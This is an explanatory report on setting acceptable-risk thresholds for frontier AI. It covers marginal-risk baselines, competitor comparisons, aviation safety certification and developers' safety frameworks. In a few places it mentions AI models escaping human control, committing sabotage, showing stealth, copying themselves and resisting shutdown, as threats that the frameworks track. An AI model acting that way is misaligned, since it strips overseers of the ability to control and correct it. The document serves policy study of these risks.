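Regulators can avoid choosing an absolute number by using a principle from European transport regulation called GAMAB (from the French for "globally at least as good"). It requires a new system to be no more dangerous than the existing state of the art, so a new railway signalling system would have to be at least as safe as current ones. This is appealing because the old system has a safety record and the public already lives with its risk. The standard also rises automatically as the state of the art improves.

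Chen, Ma and colleagues (2025), in *MARIA*, make a similar argument about AI systems that take over an existing process. An organisation often can't measure the accuracy of either the old process or the new one, because the true outcomes arrive late or cost too much to check, but it may still be able to compare the two. Driverless cars can be compared with human drivers in a similar way.

GAMAB works best when the new system replaces the old one. If a railway replaces its signals with new ones that are no worse, the total risk doesn't rise. But a frontier model usually operates alongside the models already in use, and its newest abilities may have no predecessor to compare with. Even if an AI system makes mistakes no more often than a human clerk, it may make many more in total, because it may take a million decisions in the time the clerk takes ten.

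### Marginal risk and the moving baseline

Frontier developers increasingly measure marginal risk, the risk a model adds compared with a chosen baseline. Koessler and colleagues generally prefer this to measuring total risk for dangers that existed before AI. Criminals attacked hospital networks before they had language models, for example, so it would make little sense to attribute all such attacks to a developer's model. Koessler and colleagues insist on stating the increase in absolute terms, because a 5 percent rise in deaths from heart attacks means far more deaths than a 5 percent rise in deaths from shark attacks.

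Developers also use marginal risk to decide which dangers to manage. According to the *FMF Technical Report on Frontier Risk Taxonomy and Thresholds* (2025) from the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, safety frameworks are especially valuable where a model is more than a "similarly effective alternative to existing tools".

Estimates of marginal risk depend on the baseline used. *Distinguishing Pre-AI and Post-AI Baselines in Marginal Risk Reporting* separates a "pre-AI" baseline, such as the technology of 2023, from a "post-AI" baseline that includes the most dangerous models already available. Only the post-AI baseline changes as new models are released. The paper's review of developers' policies found them inconsistent about which baseline they used.

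A moving baseline lets risk build up unnoticed. If a rule allows each release to add up to 5 percent to its predecessor's risk, ten releases can raise the risk by 63 percent (1.05¹⁰ = 1.63), even though every release passed. The table compares this rule with one that allows a total rise of 20 percent above a fixed starting level of 100.

| Release | Risk | At most 5% above the previous model | At most 20% above the starting level |
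|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 105 | Passes | Passes |
| 3 | 116 | Passes | Passes |
| 4 | 122 | Passes | Fails |
| 10 | 163 | Passes | Fails |
| 20 | 265 | Passes | Fails |

This kind of drift is not inevitable, because real developers may use less than their full allowance or add safeguards that bring the risk back down. But if it did happen, the first rule would not reveal it. *Toward Risk Thresholds for AI-Enabled Cyber Threats* (2026) argues that comparing each model with earlier AI systems can gradually make an intolerable risk seem normal.

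A fixed baseline stops the drift but is harder to use. Testers have to estimate what an attacker could have done with the tools of 2023, which gets harder each year as people forget how they worked without AI. Defences also change, so a comparison with 2023 may overstate or understate today's danger. A fixed baseline can also be unfair to later developers. If other companies' models have already used up the whole allowance, the next developer fails the test, even though holding its model back might protect nobody. Someone would have to divide the allowance among developers, who would all want a larger share.

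A regulator could reasonably ask for both figures. The rise since 2023 would show whether the total had become unacceptable, and the rise since the last model would show how much the newest release had contributed.

### Using a rival as the baseline

Some developers went further and compared themselves with their competitors. *Assessing Risk Relative to Competitors* (Williams, Dreksler and colleagues, 2025) found that at least six of the thirteen safety frameworks published by October 2025 referred to such comparisons, explicitly or by implication. These included the frameworks of Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind. Anthropic's policy at the time allowed it to lower its safeguards if a rival passed a capability threshold without equivalent protection, on the grounds that Anthropic's own contribution to the risk would then be small. OpenAI's version had more conditions, requiring the company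 to confirm the rival's conduct rigorously, announce the change, judge that overall risk would not meaningfully rise, and stay more protective than the rival.

This argument has some merit, because safeguards cost money and annoy customers, and they may achieve little if an attacker can simply use another model. But Williams and colleagues show that the total risk stays the same only if the attacker knows about the less protected model, can switch to it easily, and gains nothing from using the two together. The argument mostly fails for accidents, because the number of people who get dangerous health advice grows with the number who use a poorly protected model. It also fails for loss of control. If one model has a 1 percent chance of escaping human control, adding a second one like it roughly doubles the chance that at least one escapes.

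The comparison is also difficult because a developer must judge a competitor's model from the outside, which is harder than judging its own, and even that can be hard. When Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 in May 2025, it applied stronger protections although it had not yet determined whether the model had passed the threshold for them.

*marginal risk is bs*, a post on the forum LessWrong, compares the practice to a virus laboratory with poor security that learns of another laboratory just as bad, which doesn't excuse the first. Measuring marginal risk also has the perverse effect of making each developer look safer when the others are more reckless. In an example similar to one in the post's comments, three developers each have an independent 80 percent chance of causing a catastrophe. Together they make one 99.2 percent likely. Without any one of them the figure would be 96 percent, so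 each can truthfully claim to add only about 3 percentage points.

Courts have faced this problem before. Williams and colleagues describe a worker who gets cancer after working in five asbestos mines, when exposure at any two would have been enough. Each mine's operator could argue that its own precautions would have made no difference, but some jurisdictions hold all the operators liable anyway.

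### Who should choose the level

In *Survey on thresholds for advanced AI systems*, Schuett, Choi and colleagues (2025) put the question to experts. They invited 268 people from the expert network of the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD) and 111 other AI researchers. Of these 379 people, 166 took part in September and October 2024. Respondents rated 98 statements from −2 (strongly disagree) to 2 (strongly agree). A separate public consultation drew 45 participants.

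| Who should set thresholds? | Average rating |
|---|---|
| Panels of governments, companies, academics, civil society and affected people | 1.08 |
| Governments and AI companies together | −0.03 |
| Governments alone | −0.42 |
| AI companies for now, governments eventually | −1.03 |
| AI companies alone | −1.43 |

The experts agreed most strongly that outsiders should be able to verify whether a system exceeds a threshold (1.56) and that conflicts of interest can influence how thresholds are set (1.54). They were much less sure how to justify a level of risk. Expert opinion, limits from other industries and cost-benefit analysis all got only weak support (about 0.6 each), and inferring the level from everyday behaviour got no support. They tended to agree that other industries' limits might not apply to AI (0.82). The average score was zero on whether exceeding a risk limit should automatically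 block a release.

Private-sector respondents differed from the rest on several points. They were less keen on telling an independent public body when a model passes a capability threshold (0.5 against 1.33), and they leaned slightly against basing capability thresholds on risk limits, which the others favoured. Only about a fifth of respondents worked in the private sector, so these gaps are suggestive at best. The survey also had no question on whether thresholds were a good idea. Schuett helped to write the 2024 paper on risk thresholds, the survey and the Oxford memo, so agreement among the three is weaker evidence than agreement among independent sources would be.

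The argument for letting developers choose the acceptable level of risk is that they know the technology best. Caputo and colleagues accept this as a reason for companies to run much of the risk management, but not for letting them decide how much risk society should bear. Competition gives companies an incentive to cut corners, especially on the most capable models, which also pose the most risk. In *How to Say No to the Next AI Release*, Newman, Raman and colleagues (2025) give the example of Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro, which passed an early warning threshold for cyberattacks. They credit Google for announcing this, but note that it alone had decided where the threshold was, whether the model had crossed it and what to do next.

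Koessler and colleagues favour regulators, who have more legitimacy and better incentives than a company whose activities endanger outsiders. Legislatures have a stronger democratic claim, but they may leave others to define the acceptable level of risk, as Congress did with "adequate protection" in nuclear power. Panels can include the people who would bear the risk. Some respondents to the survey doubted that the public has the technical knowledge to contribute much. That is a fair concern about estimating a probability, but less so about deciding whether to accept it. A sensible division might have experts estimate the risk, a panel deliberate on what is tolerable, and a regulator with a legal mandate set the limit and be accountable for it.

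### Who has to prove it

Whatever level of risk is acceptable, either the regulator or the developer must bear the burden of proof. If the regulator bears it, a developer may sell a model until officials show that it is too dangerous. *Affirmative safety* argues that developers should instead have to show that their activities keep each risk below the regulator's limit, as in nuclear power and other high-risk industries. The developer has the model, the test results and the engineers, so it can produce the evidence more easily than anyone else. It also gains most from the release. Putting the burden on the developer favours caution when the risks are poorly understood, whereas putting it on the regulator rewards a company for not looking too closely.

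The necessary proof may not exist. *Affirmative safety* acknowledges that there was no known way to guarantee that a powerful model reports its beliefs accurately, and that research into models' inner workings had not yet produced findings that would meaningfully strengthen a case for safety. Requiring proof that the risk is no higher than 1 in 100,000 could therefore amount to a ban. Supporters may reply that a ban is right if nobody can show that a system is safe enough, but then they should defend it as a ban and count the benefits that would be lost.

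Ziosi and colleagues warn that a developer's structured argument for safety can't rule out dangers nobody has thought of, and that lengthy documentation may create false confidence. A regulator would need enough expertise to challenge the developer's estimates and perhaps make its own.

Koessler and colleagues describe a less drastic arrangement. If the estimated risk exceeded the limit, the company would have to notify its board or the regulator, who might have the power to veto the release, or run further tests with outside evaluators. The company would still have to argue its case, but an unreliable estimate would not automatically block the release.

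## How aviation turned a safety target into checkable requirements

Aviation regulators want the worst failures on an airliner to happen less than once in a billion flight hours, a rate too low for any test to measure. British and American regulators reached that figure gradually, often after accidents. They later had to find a different kind of evidence for software.

### Early certification

A Florida airline was selling tickets in 1914, but no federal law required American aircraft to be fit to fly until the Air Commerce Act of 1926, about twelve years later. Much of the industry wanted the law, because passengers and investors were wary of a business that anyone could enter with any machine. The act made the Department of Commerce responsible for certifying aircraft, licensing pilots and investigating accidents. In March 1927 the department issued its first type certificate, for a small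 biplane called the Buhl Airster. A type certificate approves a design and covers every aircraft built to it.

The department also had to promote flying, which became awkward when aircraft crashed. A Fokker airliner with a wooden wing broke up over Kansas in 1931, killing the football coach Knute Rockne, and officials were at first reluctant to publish their findings. The department blamed the airline for a 1935 crash in Missouri that killed Senator Bronson Cutting, but a Senate committee also blamed the department's own navigation aids. The Civil Aeronautics Act of 1938 moved regulation to a new agency and gave accident investigation to a separate board.

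In 1956 two airliners collided over the Grand Canyon, in airspace where no controller was responsible for keeping them apart, and all 128 people aboard died. After two more collisions in the spring of 1958, both between an airliner and a military jet, Congress passed the Federal Aviation Act. The act created what is now the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) and put the agency in charge of both the airspace and the safety rules. The FAA kept a duty to promote aviation until 1996, when Congress removed that duty after a ValuJet crash killed 110 people.

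### The Comet and a misleading test

The de Havilland Comet, the first jet airliner, entered service in 1952. It flew much higher than propeller airliners, so its cabin had to hold more pressure, and every flight stretched the metal skin and then let it relax. One Comet broke up near Elba in January 1954 after only 1,290 pressurised flights, and another broke up near Naples in April after only 900. The two accidents killed 56 people.

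Engineers at the Royal Aircraft Establishment in Farnborough put a third Comet in a water tank and raised and lowered the cabin pressure to simulate flights. The cabin burst after about 3,000 real and simulated flights. Repeated stretching had made a crack grow from the corner of a window, a process called metal fatigue.

De Havilland's test cabin had lasted about 18,000 cycles in fatigue testing, but the company had first loaded it to twice its working pressure to prove its strength. The overload slightly stretched the metal where the stress was highest, which made it more resistant to cracking than the metal in the aircraft in service. In 1956, American regulators changed their fatigue rules to let a maker show either that the structure would outlast its service life or that it could survive a crack until inspectors found it.

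### From automatic landing to one in a billion

For years, American regulators judged aircraft systems mainly by whether they could survive a single fault, according to the FAA's *System Design Analysis* (1982). This test works for simple aircraft, whose parts an engineer can examine one at a time, but it gives little help in deciding how many backups are enough.

Automatic landing made that question urgent. British engineers wanted airliners to land in fog too thick for a pilot to take over by sight, so a failure in the last few seconds could kill everyone aboard. Human pilots had roughly one fatal accident in a million landings, and Britain's Air Registration Board wanted automatic landing to be ten times safer, at one in 10 million. Engineers gave the Trident airliner three autopilot channels so that two could override a faulty third.

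For Concorde, British regulators extended this approach to the whole aircraft. The FAA's *System Design and Analysis* (2024) recounts their reasoning. They put the rate of severe accidents at about one per million flight hours and estimated that the aircraft's own systems caused a tenth of them:

1/1,000,000 × 1/10 = 1/10,000,000 per flight hour

That limit covered all catastrophic system failures together. Adding up every such failure for every new aircraft proved impractical, so the regulators assumed there were no more than 100 and gave each an equal share:

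1/10,000,000 ÷ 100 = 1/1,000,000,000 per flight hour

Other accounts reach the same figure from different inputs. Vertical's *Understanding aircraft system safety assessments* starts from four accidents per million hours in the 1970s, so the limit for systems would have improved on the record. Rushby's *Software Verification and System Assurance* (2009) starts from the legal phrase "extremely improbable", which means that the failure is not expected in the life of a whole fleet. A hundred aircraft flying 3,000 hours a year for 33 years fly about 10 million hours, and dividing one accident among 100 possible failures again gives one in a billion per hour for each. A fleet at that limit would average one such accident, which is a generous reading of "not expected". One in a billion seems to be more a sensible round number than a precise result.

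The limit is also a rate, so the number of accidents it permits grows with air traffic. If the world's airliners fly 50 million hours a year, a limit of one system-caused accident per 10 million hours permits five a year, and twice as much flying would permit ten. The FAA says its figures are aids for judging designs and do not represent the accident rate it expects or wants.

### Severity classes

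The FAA revised its rule in 1970 to cover combinations of faults, and in 1982 it first assigned numbers to the rule's probability terms. It classified aircraft functions as non-essential, essential or critical. The FAA's *System Design and Analysis* (1988) instead classified failures as minor, major or catastrophic, and its 2024 revision added a "hazardous" class that Europe already used.

| Class of failure | Typical effect | Permitted probability per flight hour |
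|---|---|---|
| No safety effect | Inconvenience | No limit |
| Minor | Slightly smaller safety margin, slightly more work for the crew | About 1 in 1,000 |
| Major | Significantly smaller margin, possible injuries | About 1 in 100,000 |
| Hazardous | Crew may be unable to cope fully, a few people seriously hurt or killed | About 1 in 10 million |
| Catastrophic | Several deaths, usually loss of the aircraft | About 1 in 1 billion |

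The binding rule uses terms such as "extremely improbable". The numbers for these terms are guidance, and a maker may propose another way to show compliance. No single failure may cause a catastrophe, however unlikely that failure is. A calculated probability of one in a billion is not enough if experience shows that the failure can happen.

The guidance changed more slowly than practice did. According to Wikipedia's *AC 25.1309-1*, the FAA and European regulators let manufacturers use a fairly mature 2002 draft of the revision long before it was adopted in 2024. Some of the 2024 changes came from Congress, which acted after two Boeing 737 MAX crashes and wanted manufacturers to document how quickly pilots must respond to failures.

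To apply the rule, engineers list what each system does, imagine how each function could fail, and classify the result. They then use fault trees to trace the worst failures to their causes. In 1982 the FAA recommended the Nuclear Regulatory Commission's handbook for this.

Suppose a pilot would lose control if two flight displays went blank, and each fails once in 100,000 hours. If the failures are independent, both displays will fail in the same hour about once in 10 billion hours, which meets the limit of once in a billion. But if they share a power supply that fails once in 10 million hours, both will go blank at least that often, which is 100 times the limit. The FAA said in 1982 that the most common problem in the analyses it received was that manufacturers multiplied the probabilities of failures that were not independent.

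A backup can also fail without anyone noticing. One way to satisfy the 2024 guidance is to keep the product of the backup's hourly failure rate and the number of hours it could stay broken unnoticed below 1 in 1,000. A backup that fails once in 100,000 hours would then need a check at least every 100 hours.

The guidance excludes sabotage from the outside events a maker must consider, and the American nuclear safety goals exclude it too. The FAA also considers it infeasible to assign probabilities to mistakes by pilots or mechanics. If the crew can recognise a failure and has time to respond, the analysis assumes the response will succeed. This assumption can make a design look much safer than it is when a failure startles the crew.

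### What failure-free hours can prove

Statisticians can calculate how much testing a safety claim needs if nothing goes wrong during the test. Suppose a system fails at random at an average rate of r per hour. Its chance of running for t hours without failing is e^(−rt). To be 95 percent confident that the true rate is below r, testers need a run long enough that a system failing at rate r would get through it only 5 percent of the time:

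e^(−rt) = 0.05

t = ln(20)/r ≈ 3/r

Under the zero-failure rule, showing with 95% confidence that a system fails less often than r times per hour takes about 3/r hours of testing without a failure. For a limit of one failure in a billion hours, that is about 3 billion hours, or some 340,000 years. Testing a thousand copies at once would still take 340 years, and a single failure would raise the requirement to about 4.7/r hours. A year of continuous testing without a failure supports a claim of only about one failure in 2,900 hours.

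A clean safety record can prove little if it covers few flights. Concorde carried passengers for 24 years without a fatal accident, but made only about 80,000 flights in that time. By the same rule, that was enough to show only that the fatal accident rate was below about 1 in 27,000 flights. In July 2000, a Concorde crashed near Paris, killing 113 people.

The rule also depends on strict conditions. In *Practical Statistical Evaluation of Critical Software*, Ladkin and Littlewood (2015) insist that testers must detect every failure and that future inputs must have exactly the same distribution as the test inputs. They give the example of software with a hidden maintenance mode that a certain combination of inputs switches on. The software may have a perfect record because its previous users never entered that combination, but it will fail in a new application where the combination occasionally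 occurs. In another case, developers assured assessors that their software did not depend on satellite navigation signals. The assessors switched on a jammer, and the software soon stopped working properly.

### Why software does not fit the calculation

Engineers can estimate how often an aircraft's hydraulics will fail without flying it for 340,000 years. They measure how often pumps and valves wear out and combine the results in a fault tree. Software has no ageing parts to measure this way. Its faults are there from the start, and each one causes a failure whenever the circumstances that trigger it arise.

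Butler and Finelli of NASA's Langley Research Center examined the alternatives in *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software* (1993). Their target was a failure probability of one in a billion for a ten-hour flight. Ten copies of a system that just met this target, running side by side, would take about 114,000 years on average to produce their first failure.

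One proposed shortcut is to fix faults as they appear and extrapolate from the falling failure rate. Butler and Finelli tried this with data from six programs. Even if the trend continued perfectly, finding the last fault that had to be fixed would take between 45,000 and 680,000 years, depending on the program. Faster testing helps with systems that receive few inputs, but it helps less with flight controls, which process ten or more a second.

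Another is to have three teams write the same program separately and let the versions vote. If each version fails once in a million runs, and the program runs once a second, independent failures would give the voting system about a 1 in 100 million chance of failing in an hour. If the versions fail on the same inputs, the chance could be as high as 1 in 100. In an experiment by John Knight and Nancy Leveson, 27 versions of a program each processed a million inputs. The versions failed together far more often than they would have if their failures were independent, presumably because different programmers find the same parts of a problem hard.

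Testing whether versions fail independently would also take too long. If two versions fail together once in 10 million hours, a century of testing would probably reveal nothing wrong, yet the system would be hundreds of times less reliable than the independence calculation implies. Butler and Finelli concluded that engineers must either accept a much weaker requirement or stop trying to demonstrate the strict one by experiment.

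### Graded evidence of careful work

The FAA had already stopped asking for a numerical probability of software failure. In 1982 it acknowledged that neither it nor the industry had a valid way to calculate the probability of design errors, and in 1988 it said that assessing how many software errors remained after testing was infeasible. *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems* (Littlewood and Strigini, 1993) points out that the one-in-a-billion requirement excludes software faults.

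The FAA accepted DO-178 in place of a number. This guidance comes from RTCA, an organisation in which industry and government experts write aviation standards. Rockwell Collins' *Formal Methods and DO-178C* (2012) describes the first version, from 1982, as a set of best practices. A 1985 revision defined three levels of software, and DO-178B in 1992 defined five and set objectives for developers to meet. The current version, DO-178C, dates from December 2011. It changed the core only modestly, according to AdaCore's *What is DO-178C?*, but added supplements on newer techniques, including mathematical proof that a program meets its specification.

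The level depends on the worst failure the software could cause. Level A is for software that could contribute to a catastrophe, and Level E is for software with no effect on safety. By Rushby's count, DO-178B set 28 objectives for Level D, 57 for Level C, 65 for Level B and 66 for Level A. Developers write down what the software must do, trace the code back to those requirements, review it and test it. At higher levels, someone other than the author must do more of the checking.

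Level A mainly adds stricter testing. Suppose an alarm should sound if the aircraft is low and either its wheels are up or its flaps are wrongly set. At Level B, two tests can be enough, one in which the alarm sounds and one in which it doesn't. At Level A, testers must show that height, wheels and flaps can each change the result on their own, which takes at least four tests. These tests could reveal that a programmer forgot to include the flaps, which the two Level B tests might miss.

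### Process and proof

All this work shows that the developers were careful, but it does not measure how often the software will fail. In slides titled *Scientific Certification*, Rushby sums up the attitude behind such standards: "Because we cannot demonstrate how well we've done, we'll show how hard we've tried." Rushby also asks why eight more objectives should reduce the failure rate from 1 in 100,000 to 1 in 10 million, and why one more kind of testing should reduce it to 1 in a billion.

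In *Validation of ultra-high dependability…*, Littlewood and Strigini (2011) revisit their criticism from two decades earlier. They accept that good practice is a reasonable way to achieve good results, but complain that the industry has collected little evidence of which practices work. For example, nobody records how often a property that engineers "proved" turns out to be false. Some defenders of DO-178 had used Littlewood and Strigini's own argument, that nobody can demonstrate a one-in-a-billion failure rate, to justify certifying software without a demonstration. Littlewood and Strigini would prefer regulators to openly set a less strict requirement for some systems, at least early in their working lives, and to treat this as a political decision about acceptable risk.

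The best reply to the critics is the safety record. Bishop (2013), in *Does Software have to be Ultra Reliable in Safety Critical Systems?*, imagines an airliner with 100 critical systems, each failing catastrophically once in 10,000 hours, which is about the lowest failure rate that realistic testing can demonstrate. At that rate, the world's airliners would have about 500,000 fatal accidents a year, but the real number was around 40 from all causes, including pilot error. Butler and Finelli had predicted that major disasters would almost certainly become more frequent without a major change in how engineers design and verify critical software, but that increase did not happen, at least in airliners.

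Bishop offers two explanations. Pilots and backup systems can usually prevent a software failure from becoming an accident, and engineers can remove a fault from the whole fleet once it has caused a failure. In one example, the software has a single dangerous fault, engineers have a 1 in 10 chance of fixing it after each failure, and 1 failure in 1,000 causes an accident. On average, the fault causes ten failures before it is fixed, which means 0.01 accidents. If each attempted fix takes three months and the fleet keeps flying, the average is about 0.02 accidents. Over the fleet's life, that is about 1.3 accidents per billion hours, close to the official limit.

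An incident over the Indian Ocean in 2005 followed this pattern. Software on a Malaysia Airlines Boeing 777 accepted data from a failed sensor, and the aircraft made manoeuvres nobody had commanded. New Electronics' *Meeting critical aerospace requirements with DO-178B* attributes the incident to testing that had not covered all possible inputs. The crew landed safely, and within weeks the FAA ordered airlines to change the software.

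A drawback of Bishop's argument, which he acknowledges, is that early passengers may bear a higher risk than the average suggests. Regulators did not accept such reasoning as grounds for approval. The argument also works only if most failures are survivable and somebody notices them. If a system's first failure could be a disaster, there may be no chance to learn from it.

The record does not show how much of the credit belongs to DO-178, because there is no comparable fleet of airliners whose software was written without it. The standard is also weaker at preventing mistakes in the requirements, which Rushby considers the dominant source of failure in safety-critical systems. In 1993 a Lufthansa Airbus ran off a wet runway in Warsaw after its software delayed the braking systems. The software had worked as specified, but the specification did not account for that kind of landing.

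### Learning from accidents and near misses

Aviation has to find faults before it can correct them. An international agreement dating from 1951 makes preventing further accidents the sole purpose of an accident investigation and leaves blame to the courts. The American investigator, the National Transportation Safety Board, has been fully independent of the regulator, the FAA, since 1975. It can only recommend changes, but the FAA can turn a recommendation into a binding order to inspect, repair or ground aircraft.

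In December 1974 a TWA airliner approaching Washington descended too early and hit a mountain, killing all 92 people aboard. Six weeks earlier a United Airlines crew had nearly made the same mistake. United had warned its own pilots, but the warning did not reach TWA. The FAA soon required large airliners to carry a device that warns pilots when they are about to fly into the ground.

The crash also led to a national system for confidential reports. NASA has run it since 1976 because pilots were reluctant to report their mistakes to the FAA. NASA removes names from the reports and warns the industry about hazards. A pilot who reports an unintentional violation within ten days can usually avoid a penalty. The system has received more than 2 million reports.

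Reports help only if somebody acts on them. In January 2025 an army helicopter and an airliner collided near Washington's Reagan National Airport, killing 67 people. In existing data, investigators found more than 15,000 cases since late 2021 of helicopters and airliners coming close to each other there.

Over the longer term, flying has become far safer. Arnold Barnett, a statistician at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, and a colleague estimated that a passenger's risk of death per boarding fell from 1 in 350,000 in 1968–1977 to 1 in 13.7 million in 2018–2022. Better engines, navigation and training all contributed, so it is hard to say how much of the fall the rules caused. But investigations and reports helped show which improvements were worth making.

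### Machine learning on aircraft

DO-178 assumes that people write requirements and then write code to meet them. With machine learning, a program adjusts its own internal numbers to fit examples, and nobody can trace each number to a requirement. The stricter tests of Level A don't help much, because the code that runs a neural network is mostly multiplication and addition. A few tests can exercise all of that code without showing how the network will respond to an unfamiliar runway.

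In November 2025 the European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) proposed detailed specifications for trustworthy AI in aviation, in response to the EU's AI Act. EASA expects them to maintain the current level of safety. AIN's *EASA Opens First Artificial Intelligence Consultation* (2025) reports that the public had three months to comment. The proposal covers AI that assists people (Level 1) and AI that works in a team with them (Level 2), according to Aviación al Día's *EASA Publishes Its First Regulatory Proposal on Artificial Intelligence in Aviation* (2025). It includes systems that learn from labelled examples and those that find patterns in unlabelled data. EASA planned a second proposal for 2026 to fit this general framework into the rules for each area of aviation.

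In a 2026 paper for an international meeting of regulators, EASA describes the evidence it wants from developers. They would declare the conditions in which the system is meant to work, show that it performs safely and reliably within them, test its robustness and monitor its performance. They would also have to control how they collect, select and label data. Much of this is evidence of careful work, as in DO-178, but EASA also wants a clear link to the aircraft's safety assessment, so the severity of a possible failure should still matter.

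EASA has separately proposed guidance on "advanced automation" (Level 3), in which the human user may be far away or absent. The guidance also covers reinforcement learning, in which a system learns by trial and error. With nobody there to intervene, Level 3 systems would lose one of the safeguards that Bishop credits for the good record of ordinary aircraft software.

In a 2024 roadmap, the FAA favours starting with lower-risk uses of AI and building on industry standards. The roadmap distinguishes AI that finishes learning before it enters service from AI that keeps learning in use. The first kind is easier to certify because the version in service is the one that passed the tests. If a system keeps changing, its earlier failure-free hours may be weak evidence that the current version is safe.

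## Turning acceptable risk into thresholds for AI models

Aircraft engineers can turn a limit on catastrophes into a failure limit for a single power supply because they have a list of possible failures and know roughly how often parts wear out. AI developers have neither, because nobody can list everything a general-purpose model might do, and whether harm follows often depends on a person's choices, such as whether a criminal decides a new tool is worth trying. Developers therefore have to get from a harm to a test through several steps, most of which involve some guesswork.

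### From a harm to a test

Online fraud makes a simple example, and all the numbers here are invented. The developer begins with a harm scenario, in which criminals imitate an executive's voice and talk an employee into transferring money. A risk model then turns the scenario into arithmetic. Suppose criminals make 200 attempts a year, 5 percent succeed, and each success costs the victim $10 million:

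200 × 0.05 × $10 million = $100 million a year

Suppose also that whoever is entitled to decide will tolerate a rise of $20 million, to $120 million a year. If nothing else changes, the success rate may rise to 6 percent:

$120 million ÷ (200 × $10 million) = 0.06

The developer next asks what capability a model would need to push the success rate above 6 percent. Perhaps it would have to hold a live conversation in a stolen voice without arousing suspicion, so the developer watches for that ability. Testers can't try it on real victims, so they need an indicator, such as the share of simulated calls in which volunteers playing employees agree to pay. If the volunteers pay in 5 percent of calls from people working alone and 8 percent of calls from people using the model, the model has crossed the threshold.

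A developer whose model crosses the threshold needs a safeguard, such as training the model not to imitate real people and closing the accounts of users who keep asking it to. The developer also needs a way to tell whether the safeguard works, which the same arithmetic provides. Fraudsters succeed 8 percent of the time with the model and 5 percent without it, so the average success rate stays within 6 percent only if at most a third of them get the model's help. If half the testers posing as fraudsters get past the safeguard, it isn't good enough.

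This pairing of measurements is central to the method that Stelling, Murray and colleagues (2025) recommend to developers in *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier AI Safety Frameworks*. They call the measurement of the model a key risk indicator and the measurement of the safeguard a key control indicator. If the model reaches its threshold, the safeguard must reach a matching threshold. If it can't, the developer should pause development or deployment until it can. They also want a safety margin, because dangerous abilities may appear unexpectedly. In the fraud example, a cautious developer might act at 5.5 percent.

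### What a capability score leaves out

Now suppose the model makes fraudsters no more persuasive but places calls for them, so that they make 400 attempts a year.

| Situation | Attempts | Success rate | Yearly loss | Limit of $120 million |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before the model | 200 | 5% | $100 million | Met |
| More skill | 200 | 6% | $120 million | Just met |
| More attempts, same skill | 400 | 5% | $200 million | Exceeded |
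| More attempts, less success | 400 | 3% | $120 million | Just met |

Losses have doubled because attempts have risen from 200 to 400, although the success rate is still below the developer's 6 percent threshold. With 400 attempts, the highest tolerable success rate is 3 percent, so the criterion is no longer met even though nobody has become better at fraud. A test of persuasiveness would not detect this. Only 40 of the 200 extra attempts fit within the tolerated loss, so limiting the number of calls per account might now help more than training the model to refuse more often.

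A capability threshold depends on unstated assumptions about attackers, so a threshold that was right can become wrong even if the model doesn't change. This could happen, for example, if a criminal group publishes good instructions for using the model.

Some developers take the number of attacks into account. One cybersecurity threshold in OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) covers models that remove bottlenecks to large-scale attacks, because more attacks of the existing kind could upset the balance between attackers and defenders. But the company does not estimate how many more attacks would be too many.

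Other assumptions concern who the attackers are. The changelog in Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) records that in May 2025 the company stopped requiring one of its security standards to protect against sophisticated insiders. Anthropic reasoned that the main danger from biological and chemical weapons was large numbers of users getting past a model's safeguards, and that the few employees capable of stealing the model added little to it. Google, by contrast, added background checks and dedicated insider-risk teams to its security standard for dangerous misuse in April 2026, according to *Google DeepMind’s Frontier Safety Framework v3.1*, a review by a member of GovAI, a research centre on AI governance. Two companies worried about similar weapons can therefore disagree about whom to guard against, and no test of a model's abilities could settle that disagreement. The two standards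 also differ in other respects, so this comparison doesn't show whose security is better.

### Where three developers draw their lines

Twelve developers have published safety frameworks, according to *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies*, a survey by the AI model evaluator METR. Anthropic's current policy is version 3.4, from July 2026, and Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026) is version 3.1, from April. OpenAI's framework dates from April 2025, but OpenAI (2026) still called it the foundation of its approach to the most serious risks in May 2026, and used it to assess a new model in September.

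| Danger | Anthropic | OpenAI | Google DeepMind |
|---|---|---|---|
| Biological and chemical weapons | Significant help to people with basic technical training; at a higher level, a substitute for rare experts in creating new weapons | High: meaningful help to novices with known threats. Critical: help to experts with new ones, or the whole process without human help | One level for significant harm and one for severe harm, also covering nuclear and radiological weapons |
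| Cyberattacks | No separate threshold | High: automated attacks on reasonably well-defended targets. Critical: unknown flaws found and exploited in many well-defended systems without human help | A level for severe harm |
| Automated AI research | Replacement of all research staff at no more than five times the cost, or a doubling of the pace of progress | High: like a mid-career engineer assisting every researcher. Critical: a new model generation in a fifth of the time it took in 2024 | Levels for greatly speeding up or automating AI development |
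| Loss of control | Sabotage that could plausibly raise the odds of a global catastrophe | Under study, no threshold | An early-warning level for stealth and awareness of its own situation |
| Manipulation of people | No threshold | Outside the framework | A level for severe harm |

The companies agree on the main dangers but not on the thresholds. For automated research, Anthropic's threshold is a doubling of the pace of progress and OpenAI's upper threshold is a fivefold speed-up, so the same model could cross one and not the other. Google has a threshold for manipulation, whereas OpenAI moved persuasion out of its framework in 2025 because it did not fit the company's definition of severe harm.

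OpenAI's definition of severe harm is unusually concrete: an event that kills or gravely injures thousands of people, or does economic damage in the hundreds of billions of dollars. A risk threshold also needs a probability, which this definition doesn't give. OpenAI requires safeguards to "sufficiently minimize" the risk of such harm, and its leadership decides what is sufficient after advice from an internal safety group.

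OpenAI sets thresholds only for dangers that it can measure. Several others, such as a model's ability to copy itself and resist shutdown, stay in a research category until the company understands them better. This is a sensible way to avoid meaningless scores, but it can leave a serious danger without a threshold because the danger is hard to measure.

### What follows from crossing a threshold

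Anthropic distinguishes between what it plans to do itself and what it thinks the whole industry should do. For example, once models can help people with basic training make known biological or chemical weapons, Anthropic promises to maintain at least its existing protections, which include filters on the model's inputs and outputs and controls against theft. It recommends a stricter standard for the industry, under which developers would make a strong argument that individuals and small teams will not become significantly more likely to cause a catastrophe. Anthropic expects to meet that standard at this threshold but does not guarantee it.

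Every three to six months, Anthropic also publishes a risk report, which must explain whether the benefits of its models justify the remaining risk. The chief executive and the officer responsible for the policy decide whether the report is adequate. If they rely heavily on the argument that other companies' models are dangerous anyway, the board and an outside trust that helps govern the company must also approve the report.

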